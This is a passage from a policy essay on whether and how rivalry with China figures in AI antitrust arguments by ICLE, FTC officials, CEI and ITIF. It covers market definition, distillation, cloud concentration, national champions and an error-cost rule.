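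ICLE responded on its blog, Truth on the Market, with *DeepSeek Shows Why Regulators May Be Getting AI Wrong*, which contrasted DeepSeek's arrival with regulators' warnings that a handful of firms would dominate AI. Lina Khan, who had just left the FTC, instead argued in a *New York Times* essay that DeepSeek's success showed the danger of protecting entrenched monopolies. In a passage quoted by AEI, a free-market think tank, she wrote that America's big technology firms were "at risk of being surpassed in A.I. innovation by foreign competitors". City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, replied that DeepSeek could not have succeeded if those firms were as unassailable as she suggested.

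City Journal is more convincing on whether newcomers can enter the market at all. But DeepSeek developed outside the United States with a hedge fund's backing, so its success doesn't show that an American start-up could do the same without help from a large cloud company. Khan's claim that monopoly had made American firms complacent is plausible, but one foreign company's success isn't enough to establish it.

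Brookings, whose donors include Google, Meta and Microsoft, adds that DeepSeek was not among the companies Beijing had favoured, such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. This weakens the claim that a country needs national champions (large domestic firms that the state shields or favours) to succeed in AI. Khan had attacked this idea in a 2024 speech. But Barnett notes that DeepSeek drew on open models from Alibaba as well as Meta, so a favoured firm did play some part. ICLE can accept the point about national champions and still maintain that DeepSeek gives buyers another choice.

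### Putting Chinese models in the market

ICLE makes that argument more directly in *The Missing Rival*, a 2026 Truth on the Market post. It complains that regulators worry about the American giants, OpenAI and Anthropic while Chinese developers barely appear in their market definitions or theories of foreclosure. The complaint concerns China as a commercial competitor. If buyers would switch to a Chinese model when American prices rose, leaving that model out gives the wrong answer under the ordinary consumer welfare standard.

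Enforcers test a proposed market by asking whether a single firm controlling every product in it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. Suppose American developers sell 100 units at $10 each, and each unit costs $2 to serve. They earn $800 before fixed costs. At $10.50, they would earn $8.50 a unit and would need to sell about 94 units to earn the same amount. If they would lose more than about 6% of their sales to Chinese models, the increase would be unprofitable, and the Chinese models belong in the market.

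In this invented example, four American developers supply a total of 100 units, and two Chinese developers supply another 25. The concentration index is a standard measure that sums the squares of the developers' percentage market shares, reaching 10,000 under monopoly.

| | American models only | Chinese models included |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40% | 32% |
| Developer B | 30% | 24% |
| Developer C | 20% | 16% |
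| Developer D | 10% | 8% |
| Two Chinese developers | not counted | 10% each |
| Concentration index | 3,000 | 2,120 |

Suppose that C and D want to merge. If the market includes only American models, their combined share would be 30% and the merger would raise the index by 400 points. Including Chinese models lowers those figures to 24% and 256 points. Under the current merger guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800, so this one would be presumed harmful either way. The presumption would not apply if five equal Chinese developers supplied as many units as all the Americans together, because the index would then start at 1,250 and rise by only 100. ICLE is right that the omission could matter, but whether it does depends on how much buyers use Chinese models.

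That is difficult to measure for open-weight models, which many Chinese developers give away. If an American cloud company hosts one and charges customers to use it, the Chinese developer may have no share of revenue, even though its model is holding down prices. Counting tokens processed would capture some of that use but miss companies that run the model on their own machines.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, written for ICLE, Stout (2026) argues that this competition is real and worth protecting. His main example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Even sceptical observers judged it roughly equal to the best public models of early that year. Stout concludes that open models may trail the leaders by months rather than years, so American developers can charge a premium only for what is newest or best suited to a particular use.

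Chinese developers' low prices may not last. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, describes price wars among them that have wiped out profits across the industry, while provincial governments fund rival developers. Some of these developers may fail. But Stout points out that a company giving its models away would struggle to raise prices later to recover its losses, and anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it.

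### Buyers who can't switch

Security rules keep some buyers, including parts of government, from using Chinese models. If sellers can charge those buyers a different price, an enforcer may need to treat them as a separate market. In the example, a public agency that can't use Chinese models would still face the more concentrated set of American suppliers, even if a games studio had many other options.

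That group could grow. After the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and export restrictions against Chinese developers. Stout argues that the government would find it hard to ban a freely published file but could more easily restrict purchases and hosted services. Many businesses would probably avoid a model that might soon cause legal trouble. An enforcer who counted Chinese models as competitors would have to consider whether the government was about to remove them from the market.

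### Rivals that learn from the leaders

The government's complaint against Moonshot was about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A White House adviser said the company had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a huge scale. Stout also cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

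If Chinese developers depend on distillation, they constrain the American leaders less than their test scores suggest. They could lower the price of existing abilities but would struggle to overtake the firms they learn from. American developers might also be able to weaken them by restricting access to their own models. The extent of this dependence is unclear and may vary by company. According to Brookings, DeepSeek studied open-source models, trained its own and optimised it to use less computing power. Tighter access to American models would not undo that kind of engineering.

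A follower can still be a useful competitor. If Chinese developers match each American model six months after its release, the American firm can charge a premium for only those six months before buyers have a cheap alternative. But if copying becomes so quick that nobody can recover the cost of a new model, the leaders may invest less, which would leave less to copy. Stout thinks American firms can remain profitable through efficiency and specialized products, and should do more themselves to stop fraudulent access.

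### Chips and cloud

Even if competition among AI models is strong, companies may hold market power elsewhere in the industry. The OECD reports that three companies had 74% of the world's cloud market in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The European policy institute cep later estimated Nvidia's share of graphics processors for AI at up to 92%.

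An American business that uses a Chinese open-weight model will probably still run it on a rented server, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, unless it has its own machines. In the invented example, adding Chinese developers reduced concentration among models by almost a third, but it would not change the cloud companies' shares.

Cloud companies have reason to welcome open models because they earn money from every model they host. But they may prefer to steer customers towards their own models or those of developers they partly own. If they made a Chinese model expensive or awkward to run, that model would put less pressure on the prices of American ones, even though anyone could still download it for free.

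## What their texts say about China

An argument can mention China without depending on it. One test is whether the conclusion still follows when every reference to China is deleted. If it does, the rivalry was background, or a reason to care more about a conclusion that efficiency already supported. Otherwise the rivalry is a premise, which fits within the consumer welfare standard if it treats China as a commercial competitor but not if it treats China as a strategic adversary.

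The comments that ICLE sent to the Justice Department in July 2024 do not mention China. The closest they come is a footnote quoting the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which was very worried about Chinese technology. The quotation includes the phrase "race for AI supremacy", but ICLE uses it to support the point that AI is many technologies rather than one. ICLE also tells enforcers to consider whether AI markets cross national borders, which could bring in Chinese developers, but it names none.

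The omission of China is easy to explain, since the department had asked about competition and DeepSeek's breakthrough was still six months away. Even so, ICLE made its whole case on data, partnerships and market definition without citing a foreign rival.

Worries about American leadership did appear that summer, but they were commercial, and Europe was the cautionary example. An August 2024 post on Truth on the Market attacked a joint statement on AI by American, British and European competition authorities, arguing that it could threaten US leadership. The post mentions China in a forecast, taken from another source, that China and North America would gain most from AI. *It May Be Time to Consider Reforming Global Competition Policy* (2024), also from Truth on the Market, added that if American agencies abandoned the consumer welfare standard, foreign authorities would be less likely to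 accept it, leaving American firms less sure of the rules abroad and less competitive.

### After DeepSeek

ICLE filed twice with the White House science office in 2025. Neither filing mentions China, although DeepSeek had alarmed Washington and the president welcomed arguments about American dominance. In March, ICLE wrote about sustaining US leadership and warned that restrictions on open-source AI could make the country less competitive, but most of that filing concerns copyright, conflicting state laws and the difficulty of defining AI.

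In October, Fruits and colleagues recommended "strategic forbearance", by which they mean that a government should wait and learn from experience before it imposes rules that are hard to reverse. This reasoning has nothing to do with geopolitics. Their model is a 2004 law that postponed most federal safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft while the industry gathered flight data. They describe AI as central to "economic and strategic competition" only in the last sentence, and their argument would be the same without it. Both filings are about regulation, so they are weaker evidence of what ICLE thinks China means for mergers or monopoly cases.

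Former FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak gave China more weight. Days after DeepSeek's model caused large technology companies to lose almost $1 trillion in value, Holyoak (2025) said in *A New Season at the FTC* that the United States had a strong national security interest in being first in AI, "in addition to" promoting consumer welfare. She concluded that the commission should be "circumspect when policing AI". National security lies outside the consumer welfare standard, and she presented it as a separate interest.

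Concern about national security made her cautious about enforcement against AI tools, but not lenient towards big firms in general. Her main example of overreach was a consumer-protection case against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate fake product reviews. In the same speech, she promised strong support for antitrust enforcement against large technology companies and suggested studying whether making it easier to move data between services would help competition.

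Koenig (2025) reports in *FTC's Holyoak Has Her Eyes On DeepSeek* that, three weeks later, Holyoak suggested DeepSeek could have competed unfairly if it had trained its model using ChatGPT in breach of OpenAI's policies.

In June, Holyoak (2025) warned in *Antitrust and AI* that agencies might "allow a foreign firm to win the market" if they tried to dictate the number of competitors or their prices. But she also said that the government could not shield American firms from international competition. She was more concerned about scale than ICLE was. She expected high fixed costs and network effects to push foundation models towards a few firms, and she worried that developers might attract businesses with generous access and then restrict it once dominant.

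She also imagined a foreign adversary subsidising an AI firm that sells far below cost. She said consumers would benefit from the low prices, but the firm could gain access to Americans' personal data. Swift (2025), in *US enforcers 'vigilant' for anticompetitive 'clouds' in AI future, FTC's Holyoak says*, noted that she did not name China at this point.

Her example shows a gap in the standard. If the firm lost $2 on each of 100 million subscriptions, a state that wanted the data might never try to recoup the $200 million, so a predatory-pricing case would probably fail when the security concern was greatest. Holyoak called for scrutiny "across the federal government", which seems right, because agencies that control investment, procurement and data transfers can act on a danger that antitrust law doesn't cover.

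The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 explicitly described AI as a race. The plan called for the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden and make sure they did not rest on theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation. It also called for a review of existing orders, and in December the commission set aside its order against Rytr. ICLE's March filing responded to the request for ideas for the plan but did not recommend a review of FTC cases.

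Ferguson (2025) made both kinds of argument in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, a speech he gave in Seoul that September. He feared that hasty regulation might drive AI developers to countries "perhaps hostile to our nations". On antitrust, however, he favoured caution because technology can change a market before a case is over. He also wanted the markets for chips, data centres and power to stay competitive, so that nobody could use control of them to slow AI down.

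By March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, was urging caution in antitrust scrutiny of AI. He said that concentration did not seem to be a problem because the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If two of the five wanted to merge, his argument would favour a closer look, while an argument based on the race with China might favour allowing the merger.

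### Geopolitics as an ally of the standard

Takigawa and Radic (2026) give the group's fullest treatment of China in *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again*. They argue that rivalry with China strengthens the case for the consumer welfare standard, because it has turned innovation, productivity and technological leadership into sources of national strength, and the standard already values all three. They are responding to the neo-Brandeisian complaint that the standard is too narrow because it looks only at economic results.

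They apply this to AI and semiconductors, where fixed costs are very high and large firms pay for much of the research and infrastructure. They write that some of America's main advantages in AI depend on Big Tech companies, so a policy that treats size itself as suspect could weaken the country as well as raise costs. Since nobody yet knows which models, chips or forms of organisation will work best, they want agencies to protect competition in innovation rather than design the market.

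But they don't want competition authorities to promote national champions or sacrifice competition for geopolitical aims. Governments that want to strengthen an industry can use subsidies, research funding, procurement and export controls. Takigawa and Radic would still have agencies pursue large firms for conduct that excludes rivals, acquisitions that harm competition, and practices that suppress innovation.

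The essay's legal advice is that agencies should judge conduct by its effect on competition and innovation, and should not condemn a firm for being large. This advice does not depend on China, but China raises the stakes of the efficiency argument by giving politicians who care little about consumer surplus a reason to accept it.

The alliance works only while the same policies serve both buyers' interests and national strength. Where the two aims conflict, Takigawa and Radic keep to the consumer welfare standard. Suppose two American developers propose a merger that would raise prices by 10% and suppress a promising line of research, but would give the combined firm more computing power than any Chinese laboratory. A strategist might approve the merger, but Takigawa and Radic's rule would block it. If a cheap Chinese model saved American businesses $1 billion a year but helped its developer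 catch up, their rule would count the saving as a benefit and leave any security response to export controls or procurement.

That makes their final claim, that consumer welfare looks like "a strategic necessity", stronger than their argument allows. If strategy were the reason for the standard, it would also be a reason to abandon the standard whenever a protected giant seemed more useful. Neo-Brandeisians could use the same reasoning to argue that if concentration slows innovation, rivalry with China makes breaking up large firms more urgent. The disagreement would go back to whether large firms speed up innovation or slow it down, which geopolitics can't settle.

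### When competitiveness leads the argument

China is much more prominent in CEI's *A Global Antitrust Paradox?*, a study by the economist Joseph Sullivan. He argues that Lina Khan's agenda at the FTC threatened vital national interests and, at worst, could help the Chinese Communist Party displace the United States as the leading power. He reasons that large technology firms pay for AI from past profits, so lawsuits that threaten their main businesses also threaten their research. By his account, Meta announced $33 billion of AI investment in April 2023, more than twice what venture capitalists put into AI in the first half of that year.

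Most of Sullivan's evidence is about ordinary economics. Using an index of the strictness of competition law in 134 countries, he compares changes in strictness with growth and inflation between 1960 and 2010. He estimates that adopting rules as strict as Canada's would lower US output by about 0.5%, or $134 billion, and raise consumer prices by between 0.5% and 0.98%. He accepts that governments often change other policies at the same time and describes the larger figures as plausible upper bounds. The data also end long before the current AI industry existed.

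The estimates provide little evidence about the race itself. Sullivan bases his model of a stricter American regime on the laws of Canada, France and China, so if stricter law slows growth, China's law should be slowing China's growth too. He also writes that Khan's agenda would have real economic costs "regardless of the state of geopolitics". In most of the study, then, China adds alarm to a complaint he would make anyway.

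His discussion of Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm, a British chip designer, is different. The FTC sued to stop the deal in 2021, and Nvidia dropped it a few months later. Sullivan objects that the purchase would have brought more of the chip supply chain under American control, and his objection depends on that strategic premise. Under the consumer welfare standard, the important question was whether Nvidia could use Arm's designs against other chipmakers that relied on them, several of which were also American.

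ITIF has published both kinds of argument. Its *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* (2025) criticizes the commission for seeking information from Temu, a Chinese online retailer, for its case against Amazon, a company important to American AI. Little of this criticism would apply if Temu were American. An antitrust agency would normally ask a defendant's competitors about the defendant's pricing policies, and the court can test their answers.

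Barnett's March 2026 report for ITIF also focuses on competitiveness, but it compares America with Europe. He argues that American courts have demanded evidence of harm since the late 1970s, while European authorities have tried to keep markets decentralised, and that the leading technology platforms developed in America. He calls this a natural experiment, but says that many factors contributed to the difference and that he is not asserting a cause. The two economies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much antitrust law mattered.

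Barnett's report mentions China mostly in passing. Amazon gave up its purchase of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, after European regulators raised concerns. iRobot later filed for bankruptcy, and a Chinese company appears to have bought it. Barnett uses this episode to show that blocking acquisitions can hurt the start-ups regulators hope to protect, rather than to make the national security argument it could also support.

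The table covers selected texts by these writers and nothing by Hoover's fellows. It includes CEI and ITIF for contrast.

| Date | Text | How China appears | What China does in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | ICLE, to the Justice Department | Absent | Nothing |
| By August 2024 | CEI, Sullivan's study | Throughout | Raises the stakes; a premise on Arm |
| January 2025 | Holyoak, on the FTC's new season | DeepSeek and national security | A reason for restraint |
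| March 2025 | ICLE, to the White House | Absent; general talk of US leadership | Nothing |
| June 2025 | Holyoak, on antitrust and AI | DeepSeek as a competitor; an unnamed adversary | A reason for restraint and for vigilance |
| October 2025 | Fruits and colleagues, to the White House | Absent; one phrase about strategic competition | Background at most |
| March 2026 | ITIF, Barnett's report | In passing | Background; Europe is the comparison |
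| June 2026 | Takigawa and Radic | Throughout | Raises the stakes |
| 2026 | *The Missing Rival*, on ICLE's blog | Throughout, as a commercial competitor | A premise about market definition |

China features more prominently after DeepSeek, but ICLE's own writers either leave it out, treat it as a source of competition, or cite it in support of the consumer welfare standard, which they already favored. The premise that China is a strategic rival appears most clearly in Holyoak's speeches and in work from the think tanks.

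### The argument over national champions

Industry groups have gone further than the scholars. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the Biden administration had sued large firms "instead of championing them as national assets in the race against China". Takigawa and Radic reject a policy of championing large firms as national assets, and on this important point they are closer to Khan than to the industry.

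Khan attacked the idea of national champions in a speech at the Carnegie Endowment in March 2024. She said the government had pursued antitrust cases against AT&T and IBM while other countries were backing their own giants, and she argued that the American computing industry was stronger for it. She also pointed to Boeing, which bought its last large American competitor in passenger jets in 1997 and later had serious quality problems.

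Boeing shows the risk of relying on one supplier, but it is an awkward example of antitrust officials choosing a champion. When the FTC cleared Boeing's merger, it said it had no power to approve a harmful deal for the sake of American trade, and that its decision rested on the weakness of the company Boeing was buying. IBM's history is mixed too, because the government dropped its case against the company in 1982 after 13 years.

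In 2020 Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, made a security case for breaking up large technology companies. He argued that many of them depended on Chinese customers or suppliers, so it was naive to treat them as instruments of American policy. He also thought that competition and public research would do more for innovation, and that a government with several suppliers would depend less on any one of them. Companies vary a great deal in how much they depend on China, so that argument is stronger for some than for others. His point about the government's suppliers applies more widely, and is hard to dismiss for an army or an intelligence agency that rents computing power from a few cloud providers.

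Khan has made a related argument about resilience. At the Council on Foreign Relations, she said that concentrated production also concentrates risk, citing the national shortage of infant formula that followed contamination at a single factory. If hospitals, banks and public agencies all ran their AI on one cloud, a single outage or cyberattack could stop them all. An enforcer applying the consumer welfare standard could count reliability as part of the quality each customer buys, but harm to people who are not customers, or to national defence, would fall outside the test. So Khan and Sitaraman, like Holyoak and Sullivan, go beyond the standard when they argue from security, though they argue for the opposite conclusion.

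### Adding China to the error-cost rule

The error-cost rule can take in both security arguments. Let *X* be the strategic loss from wrongly blocking good conduct and *Y* the strategic loss from wrongly allowing bad conduct. Adding them to the ordinary costs, *B* and *H*, an agency should intervene when:

*p* > (*B* + *X*) ÷ (*B* + *X* + *H* + *Y*)

If *B* is 50, *H* is 100 and there are no strategic losses, the agency should block a deal when the chance of harm is above one third. Suppose that wrongly blocking a deal also causes a loss of 50 in the country's rivalry with China. The total loss from that mistake rises to 100, and the threshold rises to one half. The agency would then allow a deal with a 40% chance of harm, which it would have blocked before.

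But a monopoly that slows innovation could also weaken the country. If wrongly allowing the deal causes a strategic loss of 100, the total loss from that mistake rises to 200. The threshold returns to one third, and the agency should block the deal after all.

China is therefore a reason for restraint only if it raises the cost of blocking by a larger proportion than the cost of allowing. That means *X* ÷ *Y* must be greater than *B* ÷ *H*, which is one half in this example. Strategic losses of 50 on each side would still raise the threshold, to 40%. So to rebut the China argument, critics need to show that the strategic costs of monopoly are large enough, not just that they exist, and defenders of restraint need to show that they aren't.

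The same loss could also be counted twice, because ICLE already includes lost innovation in the harm from wrongly blocking a deal. If a blocked investment delays a better model by a year, the harm to the people who would have used it belongs in *B*. Only the additional harm to national security belongs in *X*. Sullivan's $134 billion, for example, is an estimate of lost output and would be just as large if China were a friendly country.

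Including *X* creates a problem for defenders of the standard. They have long told neo-Brandeisians that antitrust judges should not weigh political power or other social goals, because judges can't measure these goals and may use them to justify almost any result. Strategic loss is at least as hard to measure, and companies under investigation have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.
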